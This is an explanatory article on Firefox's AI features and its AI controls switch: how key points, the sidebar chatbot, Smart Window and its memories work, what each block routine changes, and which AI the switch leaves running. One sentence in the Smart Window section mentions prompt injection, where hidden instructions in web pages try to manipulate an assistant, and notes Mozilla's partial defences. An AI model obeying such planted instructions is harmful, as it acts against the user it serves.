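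According to the source code Mozilla publishes for this feature, as of April 2026, Firefox next removes emoji from the article and splits it into sentences. It removes sentences that have fewer than 14 characters or fewer than five words, and any that don't end in punctuation, which gets rid of most headings and menu labels. Then it keeps only the first six remaining sentences.

Firefox gives the model those six sentences and tells it to rewrite them "in at most three very short sentences", focusing on the main point. The model writes its answer a fragment at a time, and Firefox adds each sentence to the card when it is complete. Firefox also prevents the model from producing line breaks. If Mozilla has activated a list of blocked words and one appears, Firefox drops that sentence and stops. Firefox shuts the engine down when the process ends. In Mozilla's early tests, most people saw the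 first key point within four seconds, and each further one took less than a second.

The key points summarize only the first six sentences of an article, which is enough to decide whether to click but a poor substitute for reading a long one. If the piece about the tram opens with a commuter waiting in the rain and first mentions the cost in its twentieth sentence, the text given to the model doesn't include the cost. Mozilla can change the number of sentences and the wording of the instruction remotely, so both may differ by now.

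In a companion file, Mozilla limits key points by region and by the language of the browser and the article. The file also defines the usage data Firefox records about previews, including how long the preview took, whether it worked, and the article's length to the nearest hundred characters. This data does not include the article's address or text.

### The sidebar chatbot

The sidebar chatbot works differently because Firefox supplies only the panel and some ready-made prompts. The AI models belong to other companies and run on those companies' servers, since they are far too large to download to a laptop. When the chatbot was a new experiment, the Mozilla Foundation presented it as a way to give people a choice, since consumers found it hard to compare AI models and switch between them.

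To start, the user clicks the sparkle button in the sidebar and picks a company's chatbot. The user then has to follow the company's login instructions and agree to its terms, according to *AI Chatbot, at your service*, which Huang posted as Jolie. Every chatbot on Mozilla's list has a free version, usually with usage limits.

Suppose the reader of the tram article opens it and gets stuck on a paragraph about municipal bonds. They select the paragraph, right-click and choose "Explain this". According to Mozilla's *Access AI chatbots in Firefox*, Firefox combines the page title, the selected paragraph and a request to explain the key concepts in simple words, with examples, into a message. It sends the message to the company whose chatbot the reader has chosen, for instance Anthropic. Claude then writes an explanation on Anthropic's servers, and the answer appears in the sidebar beside the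 article.

Mozilla wrote similar prompts for summarising a passage, proofreading it and making a quiz from it. Another option, "Summarize page", sends the page's content instead of a selection. If the user opens the panel without choosing any of these, the company gets the same information as from a visit in an ordinary tab.

From that point the company's terms apply. Whether the company keeps the conversation, and for how long, depends on its policies and sometimes on the user's settings there. Mozilla has no access to the conversation or the text people send, but it counts how often users choose each company and each suggested prompt. Mozilla recommends not sharing personal information with any chatbot.

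Link previews use only what a website shows to logged-out visitors, because Firefox fetches the page without cookies. The chatbot prompts, however, work on whatever page the user has open, which might be an email or a bank statement. Choosing "Summarize page" sends the page's contents to the chatbot's company, including anything about other people. This takes a deliberate click and is no worse than pasting the same text into the chatbot's website.

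### The choice of chatbots

At launch, users could choose from five chatbots: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat. Copilot had been added in Firefox 143 in 2025, but it was gone by 2 September 2026, when Mozilla listed the options in *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox*.

A developer called Mardak explained Copilot's removal in *remove copilot from chatbot*, an entry in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public tracker for changes to Firefox. Mardak wrote that Copilot was ending support for the sidebar chatbot as of 18 August, so the decision seems to have been Microsoft's. Mardak gave no reason for it. Mozilla hid Copilot from the menus remotely in Firefox 143 and later, then made the change permanent in version 157. Mardak also raised the idea of pointing existing Copilot users to Smart Window, Firefox's own AI assistant,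 but noted that it was not available everywhere.

The removal of Copilot made the chatbot's description on the AI controls page out of date, because it named all five companies. Mozilla replaced the names with "Choose from multiple providers" so that it wouldn't have to rewrite the sentence whenever the list changed. It was slower to update some of its other pages. *AI-Powered Chatbot*, which promotes the feature, still included Copilot.

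The four remaining chatbots are Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral's, which Firefox has called Mistral Vibe since version 155. Mozilla's *AIChatbot*, a reference page for administrators, also lists HuggingChat and "localhost" as built-in options, although neither is in Mozilla's lists for ordinary users. "Localhost" means the user's own computer, so the sidebar can in principle show a chatbot that sends nothing to an outside company, but users have to install and run the model themselves.

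### What leaves the computer

Trying all four on-device features once would leave more than 600 MB of models on disk, most of it for link previews and alt text. On a new installation, each feature starts as Available. The table leaves out the model downloads themselves and the usage data that Firefox sends to Mozilla.

| Feature | Where the model runs | What leaves the computer | State on a new installation |
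|---|---|---|---|
| Page translation | On the device | No page text | Available; the user starts each translation, and the first one in a language pair downloads the model |
| Alt text for images in PDFs | On the device | Nothing from the image or PDF | Available where Mozilla has released it; the user must set it to Enabled |
| Tab group suggestions | On the device | No tab titles or addresses | Available; the first click on the suggestion button downloads two models |
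| Key points in link previews | On the device | A request to the linked website for the page, without cookies | Available in supported regions and languages; the user must opt in to key points |
| Sidebar chatbot | On the chatbot company's servers | Whatever the user types, plus the page title and the selected text or page content when the user chooses a suggested prompt | Available; the user must choose a company and accept its terms |

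## What happens inside Firefox when the switch is turned on?

Mozilla built the five launch features at different times and gave each its own preferences, so before February 2026 people who wanted none of them had to change many entries in about:config. In autumn 2025, when Firefox 144 was current, Windows Report's *Firefox now lets you disable AI* listed nine entries that it said would disable most of the AI in Firefox when set to false. The list had no entry for translation.

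One of the nine, browser.ml.enable ("ml" stands for machine learning), didn't work as a master switch, though it looks like one. EpicTux123 reported in *"Ask an AI Chatbot" context menu is not hidden* that "Ask an AI Chatbot" still appeared in the right-click menu for pages in Firefox 144 after browser.ml.enable, browser.ml.chat.enabled and extensions.ml.enabled were all set to false. It had not appeared there in Firefox 143.

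Bug 2003760, a Bugzilla report from December titled *browser.ml.enable doesn't control the control menu nor the sidebar's AI chatbot*, described the same problem more generally. In it, julienw wrote that turning the preference off left the chatbot's sidebar and right-click menu item in place. julienw added that people who don't want AI expect such a preference to cover everything, and that users were "fiddling with prefs directly", which was "not great".

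This is probably because browser.ml.enable controls the engine that runs models on the user's computer. The sidebar chatbot doesn't need that engine, because it only displays another company's website.

### From the click to the block

The account below follows Firefox's source code as it stood on 3 April 2026, ten days after the release of Firefox 149. By then the list of AI features had six entries, the five from launch and Smart Window. When a user turns on the switch, Mozilla's settings code does the following:

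1. Firefox moves the switch back to "off" and opens a confirmation dialog that names the six features. If the user cancels, nothing changes.
2. If the user confirms, Firefox goes through its list of registered features. For each one it writes "blocked" to a preference that records the user's choice, such as browser.ai.control.translations, and then runs the feature's block routine, the piece of code that shuts it down.
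3. Firefox writes "blocked" to browser.ai.control.default, a global preference that records the position of the switch.
4. Firefox sets extensions.ml.enabled to false, which stops extensions from using its AI engine.

Firefox also records in its usage data that somebody moved the switch. In the second step, it skips any feature that an employer or school has locked by enterprise policy.

That step overwrites whatever the user had chosen before, so users who want exceptions have to turn on the switch first and make them afterwards. In stef's thread, Alarm-Siren understood the switch to set only the default, without affecting choices that users had made themselves. When another tester wanted to keep translation and image descriptions and block everything else, Alarm-Siren advised setting those two to Enabled and the others to Blocked, and then turning on the switch. With the April code, turning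 on the switch last would block translation and image descriptions too.

Firefox also doesn't wait for the block routines to finish. Deleting a large model can take a moment, so the menus may show Blocked before the file is gone. If Firefox fails to delete the files for translation or link previews, the menu still shows Blocked, and the error goes to a log that few users open. Users can check whether an optional model is gone on the On-Device AI page in about:addons.

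### What the block routines do

Each feature has its own block routine because the features have little in common. Mozilla wrote a template that requires developers to supply code for enabling each feature, blocking it and making it available again. If a developer leaves one of these out, Firefox produces an error when it tries to run the missing code. According to the template, blocking should normally include deleting downloaded models and removing the code that detects clicks and key presses.

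To block translation, Mozilla's routine sets browser.translations.enable to false, shuts down the translation engine and deletes the language files. The preference existed years before the switch, but users could change it only in about:config. Firefox also wasn't designed for translation to be turned off while the browser was running, when a tab might be halfway through a translation.

*Make Translations UI States Reactive to Changes in Feature Enabledness* explains that Firefox had to track translation separately for each tab so that it could remove the button from all of them and restore it correctly later. Mozilla withdrew parts of the change twice because automated tests failed. The developer, nordzilla, added 22 new tests and rated the risk of putting the change into Beta as medium, with 24 days left before release.

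A tester then checked what disappeared when translation was blocked:

- the translation button in the address bar, in every tab and window, even during a translation
- "Translate Page..." in the main menu
- the right-click option for translating selected text
- the "translate" shortcut in the address bar
- the contents of about:translations, a page where people can paste text to translate

Blocking AI in link previews turns off the whole preview, including the title, picture and estimated reading time. This happens because Mozilla's routine sets browser.ml.linkPreview.enabled to false, even though the menu on the AI controls page is only for key points. Someone who wants to avoid only the AI summary can keep the preview by leaving the menu at Available and not opting in to key points.

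The same thing appears to happen with PDFs, where it matters more. Mozilla's routine for alt text deletes the model and sets three preferences to false. Two of them concern the automatic descriptions and the model download. The third is pdfjs.enableAltText, which a comment in the code describes as covering alt text "regardless of method". If that comment is accurate, turning on the switch also removes the option to write a description by hand, so people can no longer use Firefox to make the images they add to a PDF accessible. Mozilla could have blocked the AI without changing the third preference.

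Firefox takes a narrower approach with tab groups, turning off only the AI suggestions. In Mozilla's automated test, this sets three preferences to false, all specific to those suggestions, and deletes both models. Ordinary tab groups have a separate preference and should keep working.

When a feature is blocked, Firefox also hides some of its settings outside the AI controls page. The Tor Project, which builds its own browser from Firefox's code, reviewed the code change that does this in March 2026. In that review, *Review Mozilla 2012344*, a developer named henry considered whether Tor could use the same code to hide Mozilla's remaining AI settings.

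The routines delete the downloaded models, but llama.cpp and the rest of the feature code that comes with Firefox stay on disk. The switch also leaves browser.ml.enable unchanged, so the general engine for running models remains available to any part of Firefox that isn't on the list.

Another tester, TechHorse, asked whether turning off AI would delete data the features had stored about the user. The question matters most for Smart Window, which saves past chats and facts about the user, called "memories". By 29 April, Mozilla had written tests for a change to Smart Window's own menu. If a user chooses Blocked there and has saved chats or memories, Firefox asks for confirmation and then deletes them. If there is nothing to delete, it blocks Smart Window immediately. These tests cover only the individual menu, not the main switch.

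### The menu item that survived blocking

A block routine works only if its developer remembers every place where the feature appears. In late January 2026, just before the public test in Nightly, the routine for the sidebar chatbot did not cover the right-click menu, where a developer who had blocked the chatbot could still find the option to ask an AI about the page.

This was bug 2013431. Mardak (2026), in *blocking chatbot should also hide page entrypoint*, explained that browser.ml.chat.enabled controls the sidebar and browser.ml.chat.page controls the item in the page menu. The block routine had changed the first preference but not the second. Mardak added the second a day after opening the report. A tester then confirmed the fix in Beta 148.0b10 and in the Nightly build of 1 February, about three weeks before the public release.

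The same preference almost certainly explains why EpicTux123 still saw the menu item in Firefox 144 after turning off browser.ml.chat.enabled. The nine entries that Windows Report listed don't include that preference either. So for several months, users who followed published instructions could miss this menu item, and Mozilla's developers later missed it too.

Mozilla fixed the problem before most people could encounter it, and the patch included a new automated test, so this menu item is unlikely to reappear unnoticed. But tests cover only the buttons and menu items that somebody thought to check. Part of the chatbot was still visible even though it was on the list, had a block routine and showed as Blocked in the settings.

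### How Firefox decides which state to show

To choose between Available, Enabled and Blocked for a feature's menu, Firefox looks at the feature's own preference, the global preference and the feature itself. A feature's own preference starts out as "default", meaning that the user has not made a choice about it. In simplified form, the rule is:

```
if own preference is "blocked"
   or (own preference is "default" and global preference is "blocked")
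   or the feature's own check finds it blocked:
       show Blocked
otherwise, if own preference is "enabled"
   or the feature's own check finds it enabled:
       show Enabled
otherwise:
       show Available
```

Translation has no Enabled state, so its menu offers only Available and Blocked. The chatbot's menu shows the name of the chosen company instead of Enabled.

Because of the second condition, the global preference applies only while a feature's own preference is "default", so a user can make an exception by giving the feature any other value. Firefox therefore stores "available" when a user restores translation with the switch on. If it cleared the preference instead, the value would return to "default" and the menu would immediately show Blocked again.

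Mozilla's automated tests from March 2026 match this rule. One test sets the global preference to "blocked" and the preference for tab groups to "enabled", and passes only if every feature except tab groups counts as blocked. The test checks only the usage data that Firefox derives from these preferences, so it would pass even if a feature marked as blocked were still running.

The third condition covers older settings. Somebody who set browser.translations.enable to false years ago will see translation as Blocked, even if they have never used the AI controls page. But for link previews, Firefox checks only the user's region and language and any enterprise policy. If somebody has turned off link previews in about:config, the menu for key points still shows Available, even though no preview will appear.

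Region and language also determine whether a menu appears. In the April code, automatic alt text requires an English-language version of Firefox, so users of the German version would not see its menu. Turning on the switch blocks these hidden features too, because Firefox goes through the whole list of features, not just those with visible menus.

### Features that Mozilla adds later

Suppose a user turns on the switch in March and Mozilla adds a new AI feature in June. Firefox has never written to the new feature's preference, so its value is "default". The global preference is "blocked", so under the rule above the new feature is Blocked. Smart Window, the first feature added to the list after launch, fits this pattern, since its preference starts at "default" in Mozilla's tests for its menu.

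Developers have to register each new AI feature for the switch to block it, because Firefox cannot recognise AI in its own code. Mozilla keeps a fixed list of feature names in one file. A developer who adds a feature must put its name there, connect it to its preference and its block routine, and create a menu for it on the settings page. The confirmation dialog has a separate list of features, so somebody has to add a line there by hand too.

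Smart Window needed this kind of work. When Mozilla tidied up its preferences in February, Mardak noted in *remove separate smartwindow.preferences.enabled pref* that a different preference would control its visibility for the time being, and that this would probably change once a separate task connected Smart Window to the AI controls. By November 2026 the list had grown to eight. Mozilla's *AIControls*, a reference page for administrators, adds speech recognition and custom widgets (from Firefox 162).

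If nobody registers a feature, the switch has no effect on it and the settings page doesn't show it. Mozilla's promise to block future AI features therefore depends on its staff deciding, each time, that a feature counts as generative AI and should be registered.

Registration alone may not be enough to block a new feature. The rule determines what the menu shows, but a menu that shows Blocked doesn't hide a button elsewhere in the browser. The block routines hide such buttons for the existing features. Firefox runs those routines when the user confirms the switch, and the settings code has no step that runs them again after an update. In the example, the block routine for the feature that arrived in June hasn't run.

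The new feature then stays hidden only if its own code checks the global preference. The four on-device features from launch don't do this. According to a comment in the translation code, its check "could" include the global preference but uses only browser.translations.enable, because that preference shows or hides the buttons. Alt text, tab groups and link previews also rely on their own preferences. This causes no problems for people who use the switch, because the block routines change all of those preferences.

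If somebody sets browser.ai.control.default to "blocked" in about:config instead of using the switch, the menus for untouched features will change to Blocked. But the four on-device features should behave as before, because no block routine has run. People who share lists of preferences for turning off AI could easily make the mistake of relying on this preference alone, since its name suggests that it controls everything.

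A new feature built like the old ones and visible by default would have the same problem after an update, with the settings page showing it as Blocked while its button appeared in the toolbar. Developers can prevent this by making the feature check the global preference or by keeping it hidden until the user turns it on. Mozilla's template requires neither. It defines a blocked feature as one that can't be used because of the user's environment or an enterprise policy, and doesn't mention the switch.

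Mozilla may have built the newer features differently. For each of the five launch features, the *AIControls* page lists both a new preference that begins with browser.ai.control and at least one older preference. For Smart Window, speech recognition and custom widgets, it lists only the new kind. The code for these three features may therefore read the new preferences directly, which would make it easier for them to also follow the global preference.

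If a user finds a new feature that is visible despite being marked Blocked, they can fix this by setting its menu to Available and then back to Blocked, which runs the block routine.

### Turning the switch off again

The table shows the state in each menu for an imaginary user. At the start, they have opted in to alt text for PDFs, used the sidebar chatbot's own menu to block it, and not changed the translation setting. We assume that Mozilla has registered the new feature and that the user doesn't opt in to it.

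| Step | Translation | Alt text | Sidebar chatbot | New feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, with the switch off | Available | Enabled | Blocked | Does not exist yet |
| The user turns on the switch | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Does not exist yet |
| The user restores translation | Available | Blocked | Blocked | Does not exist yet |
| Firefox updates to a version with a new feature | Available | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
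| The user turns off the switch | Available | Available | Available | Available |

By the last row, the user has lost both of their original choices. The chatbot is back, even though they had blocked it individually before using the switch. They had also opted in to alt text, and must now opt in again and wait for Firefox to download the model a second time.

When the user turns off the switch, Firefox goes through the same list and makes every feature available unless it is currently enabled. A comment in the code describes this as resetting each feature to its default state "unless it was manually enabled". The code has no similar exception for features that the user blocked manually.

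Firefox couldn't make such an exception with the information it keeps. When the user turned on the switch, Firefox wrote "blocked" to every feature's preference, including the chatbot's, which already had that value. A block the user chose now looks identical to one set by the switch. Firefox could solve this by saving the settings before overwriting them.

Turning the switch off does not change translation if the user has already restored it. Restoring it sets browser.translations.enable back to true, and Firefox treats translation as enabled whenever that preference is true. The user therefore keeps any language files downloaded since restoring it.

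Losing an individual block in this way doesn't break Mozilla's promise to keep users' choices across updates, because it happens only when the user moves the switch. It could still surprise someone who turns the switch off to try one new feature and finds the chatbot back in the sidebar. Leaving the switch on and changing only that feature's menu is a safer way to try it.

### The AI engine for extensions

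The switch also affects extensions, which don't have a menu on the AI controls page. Since Firefox 134, extensions have been able to ask the browser to run a model on the user's computer, so their developers don't have to supply an engine. Mozilla's *WebExtensions AI API* describes this as a trial. The extension needs the trialML permission, and the preferences browser.ml.enable and extensions.ml.enabled must both be true.

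Turning on the switch sets extensions.ml.enabled to false, so extensions can no longer use Firefox's engine. According to a comment in the settings code, extensions have no separate menu because the interface is still a trial. Anyone who wants to block AI everywhere except in one extension would have to change extensions.ml.enabled back to true in about:config, which would also open the engine to every other extension with the same permission.

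Turning off the switch sets extensions.ml.enabled to true, whatever its value was before. According to Mozilla's documentation, the AI interface this preference controls is on by default only in Nightly, and users of Beta and Release have to turn it on themselves. If so, a Release user who turns the switch on and then off again ends up with the interface enabled, even though it was off to begin with.

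The documentation may be out of date on this point. It also tells users of the public version to turn on browser.ml.enable, but that setting must now be on by default, because otherwise Firefox would show alt text as Blocked on every new installation. The risk is small in any case, because extensions still need the trialML permission to use the engine.

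## Has the switch covered the AI features added since February 2026?

Since the launch, Mozilla has added Smart Window, on-device speech recognition and custom widgets to the list of features the switch blocks on desktop. Only Smart Window had clearly reached the public by early December 2026, and Mozilla put it on the list before the public beta began. On 2 September, Mozilla repeated its promise that the switch would cover future features. Smart Window has been the only real test of that promise on desktop so far, and Mozilla's code and documentation suggest that the company kept it.

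| Feature | Arrival on desktop | Entry in AI controls |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Window | Beta from Firefox 150 (21 April 2026) | In the source code by 3 April |
| On-device speech recognition | No version given; apparently still on Mozilla's roadmap on 7 October | In the administrators' reference by November |
| Custom widgets | Firefox 162, due 8 December | In the administrators' reference, from the same version |

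### From AI Window to Smart Window

In January 2026, developers had only just made it possible to open an AI Window, and Mozilla's *Take note split view is ready for testing* (2026) described the work as "still extremely early days". By March, the feature was called Smart Window and reviewers were trying a preview. Mozilla employee laustin explained in *Smart Window Beta Feedback* that the company started its early test with a small number of people from the waiting list.

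Firefox 150 brought the Smart Window beta to the United States and Canada, where Mozilla offered it to users gradually. Users must have a Mozilla account, accept extra terms and, under Mozilla's *Smart Window Terms of Use* (2026), be at least 18. Since version 151.0.2, they have been able to make Smart Window the default, so that Firefox opens one when it starts. Mozilla extended the beta to France in September. Cubbins (2026) reported in *Firefox expands Smart Window beta rollout* that Mozilla offered it to more users later that month.

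Mozilla first presented the product as a place to chat with an assistant, but found that testers increasingly used it for ordinary searching and navigation. In August, Mozilla's *Smart Window* announced web answers with sources, suggestions for grouping tabs, and picture previews of pages in the browsing history.

### How the assistant answers a question

The sidebar chatbot can't see the user's browsing history or open tabs, but the Smart Window assistant can use both. Suppose someone looked at hotels in Denver last week and now wants the links. Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* describes roughly these steps:

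1. A small model on the user's computer decides whether the text is a question for the assistant or an ordinary web search.
2. If it is a question, Firefox looks through the page titles and addresses in the browsing history, opens the relevant pages in the background and takes useful text from them.
3. Firefox combines the question, that text and any relevant "memories" about the user into a prompt, and sends it to a Mozilla server.
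4. Mozilla forwards the prompt to an outside AI model. The company running the model sees Mozilla's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) instead of the user's.
5. If the model doesn't have enough information, Mozilla sends a query to a search company, Exa, and returns the results to the assistant.
6. The answer appears in the chat with a list of the memories it used, and the user can ask again without them.

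When the user types a question in the sidebar, the assistant automatically uses the page on screen, and the user can add other recent tabs. According to Mozilla's *Get started with Smart Window*, the assistant can't use private windows, passwords, payment information, files on the computer or unread emails. But an open email counts as a page, so its text can leave the computer as part of a prompt.

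Mozilla says that chats stay on the user's computer and that neither it nor the model companies store them. Sending prompts through Mozilla's server makes it harder for the model company to tell who is asking, but any personal details stay in the prompt, so a page that contains the user's name may still identify them.

Firefox may use memories or earlier chats to adjust an ordinary search, which the user's search engine then handles under its own privacy policy. The search engine could therefore receive information about the user that they didn't type.

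Web pages can also contain hidden instructions meant to manipulate an assistant that reads them, an attack called prompt injection. Mozilla's *Is Smart Window safe and private* lists some defences, such as limiting the length of the tab titles that Firefox sends to the assistant. These reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

### What Firefox remembers

A memory is a short statement about the user, such as "Researches local hiking trails". To create memories, Firefox sends browsing and chat history to a Mozilla server, which infers the user's interests and returns them for storage on the user's computer. When the user first opens Smart Window, the history sent can cover up to 60 days of browsing or 3,000 items, whichever limit comes first, according to Mozilla's *Memories in Smart Window*. Firefox later updates the memories in the background, for example after the user visits 30 new pages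 or sends ten messages.

With memories on, Firefox sends browsing history to Mozilla without a separate click each time, including history from ordinary windows. This is far more than the launch features send. Mozilla says it keeps none of this data after processing and filters out sensitive subjects such as health and finance, but users can't verify what happens on its servers.

In March, OMG! Ubuntu (2026) tried the preview and found memories drawn from searches and website visits made months before the reviewer turned the feature on. Firefox had not made this clear beforehand. Mozilla called it a "flub" and said it would refine the introduction that new users see, according to a forum post that quotes the review, *I was reading a review of Firefox’s experimental Smart Window feature*.

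By May, the setup screen let people choose whether Smart Window could learn from their chats and browsing, but It's FOSS's *I Tried Firefox Smart Window, and It Won Me Over a Little* found both boxes already ticked. Smart Window as a whole is opt-in, but users of that version had to opt out of memories, so someone who wanted help with a single page could send Mozilla two months of browsing history by accepting the defaults.

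### Models, Mistral and Exa

In May users could choose from three models, which Mozilla's *Model choices in Smart Window* labelled by their strengths. Google's gemini-2.5-flash-lite was "Fast", Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was "Flexible" and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B was "Personalized". Mozilla based the labels on its own comparisons, in which the Google model gave shorter answers more quickly than the others. It also tested how models handled harmful content and considered running costs. Each user has a daily limit that resets at midnight Eastern Time. Mozilla has since upgraded the Google model to gemini-3.1-flash-lite.

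Users can also connect their own model. Mozilla's *Custom Models in Smart Window* explains how to use an outside service or a program such as Ollama, which runs models on the user's computer. Requests to a custom model don't pass through Mozilla's server, so a local one is the most private choice. Setting it up takes some technical skill, and Mozilla warns that Smart Window may not work as expected with it.

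On 16 September Mozilla announced a partnership with the French AI company Mistral, whose chatbot was already available in the sidebar. Mozilla added the Mistral Small 4 model to Smart Window and opened the beta in France, with support for French. It said it had chosen the model partly because it handled several languages well, and planned to reach more European countries later in 2026. Users can pick a different model.

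Enzor-DeMeo presented the deal as a way to let AI companies compete inside an independent browser. That is a clearer case for AI in Firefox than he made in December, because Mistral has no major browser. The announcement doesn't mention payment, so it is still unclear whether such partnerships would make Mozilla less dependent on Google.

The partnership with Exa dates from August. When the assistant needs current information, it searches the web automatically, without the user turning anything on. Exa finds and ranks relevant passages for an answer that links to its sources, and Mozilla can restrict which websites it uses. For instance, an answer about how to use Firefox can draw on Mozilla's own support pages instead of a blog. Mozilla's *Firefox and Exa* describes a "zero-data-retention commitment", and Mozilla says the queries contain no personal identifiers linking them to the user.

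Neither the Mistral nor the Exa partnership added an entry to the desktop AI controls page. On desktop, Mistral's model and Exa's search are both parts of Smart Window, so blocking Smart Window blocks them too.

### What blocking does to Smart Window

Mozilla's source code from March, before Smart Window's public beta, already contains text for the feature's entry on the AI settings page. According to the help page, Smart Window "will already be blocked" for anyone who has turned on the switch. Some Nightly testers may have had access to Smart Window before Mozilla connected it to the switch.

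This evidence, all from Mozilla, is good evidence that developers registered Smart Window, but weaker evidence that every button stayed hidden for people who had turned on the switch in February. Registration alone doesn't guarantee that, as the chatbot's leftover menu item showed in January.

To test the switch directly, someone in the United States could turn it on in Firefox 149, update to a version that offers them Smart Window, and check whether "New Smart Window" appears in the menu. They would also need a second computer or Firefox profile with the switch off, because a missing menu item might only mean that the gradual rollout had not reached them.

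Blocking is supposed to remove every way of opening Smart Window. If the user had made Smart Window the default, Firefox goes back to opening ordinary windows, which Mozilla now calls Classic Windows.

It is unclear whether the main switch deletes Smart Window's memories. Choosing Blocked in Smart Window's own menu does delete them, after a confirmation. Deleting browsing history and chats doesn't, and unticking the learning boxes only stops Firefox from creating more. For anyone who has used Smart Window, it is safest to choose "Delete all" under Manage memories before turning on the switch.

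Smart Window has one menu for all its features, and Mozilla keeps adding more. The assistant can currently group or close tabs but can't click buttons on websites, fill in forms or buy anything. OMG! Ubuntu thought Mozilla was right to leave these abilities out, given the legal trouble over Perplexity's Comet browser. But Mozilla's *See what's next for Firefox*, a roadmap last updated on 7 October, lists form filling and an option to have Smart Window watch a page for changes.

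This makes no difference to someone who blocks all AI, since new abilities should disappear along with the window. It matters more to someone who uses Smart Window only to summarise pages, because form filling would involve far more personal information and could be added under a menu they have already enabled. Mozilla says users will control what Smart Window can access, so it may add a separate setting, but its promise to block future features doesn't require one.

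### Speech recognition and custom widgets

Mozilla's reference for administrators describes the speech recognition entry as covering recognition on the user's device, but doesn't give the version that introduced the feature. In October the roadmap still listed "Speech to text" for desktop as a coming feature, with no data leaving the device. This is probably the same feature. If so, Mozilla may have created the entry before releasing the feature, which would help it keep its promise.

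Speech recognition, like translation, is an older technology that still fits Mozilla's definition of generative AI. The roadmap also includes automatic captions for videos and podcasts. These would presumably need speech recognition too, so Mozilla will have to list them under the same entry or add a new one.

Custom widgets are small tools that AI generates in Firefox's Widget Studio. Users must opt in through Firefox Labs, the settings page for experimental features. The widgets' policy entry starts with version 162, but Mozilla's notes for the 162 Beta don't mention them. If the widgets arrive in that version, they will have had an entry from the start.

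Another widget, a daily crossword, has already reached users without its own entry in that reference. In July, OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reported that Mozilla was adding it to Firefox's New Tab page. The puzzles use recent news summarised by Particle, an AI news reader, and link to articles that help with the answers. In late August, the crossword began replacing a World Cup widget for many users in English-speaking regions, according to Mozilla's *Icons lots of them* (2026).

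Nothing in the administrators' reference indicates that the switch hides the crossword. Mozilla could reasonably compare the puzzle to AI-generated content on a website, which the switch isn't meant to block, because Particle's AI runs before the puzzle reaches Firefox. But users choose which websites to visit, whereas Mozilla put the puzzle on the page that opens with every new tab. Someone who took "Firefox without AI" literally could fairly complain if the puzzle appeared with the switch on.

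### AI controls on phones

AI controls came to phones twelve weeks after desktop. In *Move AI Controls into Nightly*, Tighe turned the feature on in Android test builds of version 151 and described it as a way to block future AI features. Mozilla then began releasing it on Android and iOS on 19 May, the day Firefox 151 came out.

The lists are shorter than on desktop, partly because the sidebar chatbot and Smart Window aren't available on phones. Mozilla's *AI controls are here for Firefox mobile* (2026) names two features for each system, and says that what people see may vary by device and location:

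- **Android:** website translation and voice search
- **iOS:** website translation and Shake to Summarize, which summarises a page when the user shakes the phone

Firefox on iOS and Firefox on computers both have a single "Block AI enhancements" switch as well as individual controls, according to iDownloadBlog's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox on iOS and computer*. These are in the three-dot menu, under Settings and then AI controls.

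On iPhones, Quick Answers uses Exa's search to give one-sentence answers from the web. It produces new text, so the switch should block it under Mozilla's definition. But Mozilla's May announcement doesn't name it, though the features listed there were only examples, and the August announcement about Exa doesn't mention AI controls. Mozilla plans to add follow-up conversations to Quick Answers, which would make it more like a chatbot and make a clear entry in AI controls more important.

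## What AI does the switch leave running?

Some AI keeps running in Firefox after a user turns on the switch, because the switch doesn't cover what Mozilla calls traditional machine learning. It also doesn't affect AI in websites and search engines, or extensions that contact outside AI services. One feature that stays on processes the user's browsing history, but only on their own computer.

### Searching the history by topic

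That feature is semantic history search, which finds pages the user has visited by topic instead of by exact words. In *Try out the new 'Semantic History Search' feature and share feedback here!*, Jon gave the example of a basketball fan who has visited NBA.com. An ordinary history search for "basketball" misses the site because the word isn't in its title or address, but the semantic search finds it.

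According to Mozilla's source code from March 2026, the search works like this:

1. Firefox selects up to 10,000 pages from the history, favouring those the user visits often or has visited recently.
2. A model turns each page's title and description into an embedding, in this case a list of 512 numbers. Firefox does this in the background, 25 pages at a time, and stores the results in a database on the computer.
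3. Once at least half of the selected pages have embeddings, the address bar can use them.
4. When the user types a search, Firefox makes an embedding of that too and compares it with those of the pages.

The comparison uses cosine distance, where q is the embedding of the search and p is that of a page:

d = 1 − (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The distance is 0 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. Firefox ranks the closest pages first, with a default cut-off of 0.6.

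Not everyone has this feature. Mozilla turned it on in Nightly and Beta from version 145 (mak, *Enable Semantic History Search in Nightly and Beta*). In other editions it depends on a preference, places.semanticHistory.featureGate, and the code allows for experiments and gradual rollouts. It also needs a computer with enough memory and processor cores. By default, it works only in English-language versions of Firefox in seven countries, including the United States, Britain and Canada.

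The switch doesn't turn the search off. Neither Mozilla's April list of features to block nor the November list in its reference for administrators includes it. The search depends on browser.ml.enable, but the switch doesn't change that preference.

Leaving history search outside the switch fits Mozilla's definition of generative AI, since the search ranks existing pages and writes nothing new. But Mozilla hasn't applied the definition consistently. Tab group suggestions also find related pages by comparing embeddings, yet Mozilla called them generative AI and put them under the switch. In its first public test, history search used a version of MiniLM, the same model that compares tabs.

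Firefox also builds the history search database in the background, whereas it suggests tabs only after the user clicks. Osmose, who replied to Jon, wanted the search to be opt-in and would not consent to a model processing their data, "even locally". Someone with that objection could reasonably assume that turning on the switch had stopped the processing.

Users can stop the semantic history search by turning off browsing history suggestions on the Search page in Firefox's settings, because Mozilla's code runs the search only when those suggestions are on. This also removes ordinary history suggestions from the address bar and leaves any existing semantic search database on disk. Setting places.semanticHistory.featureGate to false in about:config turns off only the semantic search, and Firefox deletes the database after a restart.

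### Other suggestions and image search

The address bar also offers suggestions from bookmarks, open tabs, search engines, Mozilla and sponsors. These are on by default, but users can turn them off, according to Mozilla's *Customize Firefox Suggest settings*. Many need no machine learning, since finding a typed word in a bookmark's title is simple matching. But Mozilla's *MLSuggest.sys.mjs*, a file in Firefox's source code, supports "ML based suggestions around intents and location". For example, a model might classify "pizza in Boston" as a search for a restaurant in that city. Turning off suggestions from Firefox and from sponsors should remove these ML-based suggestions.

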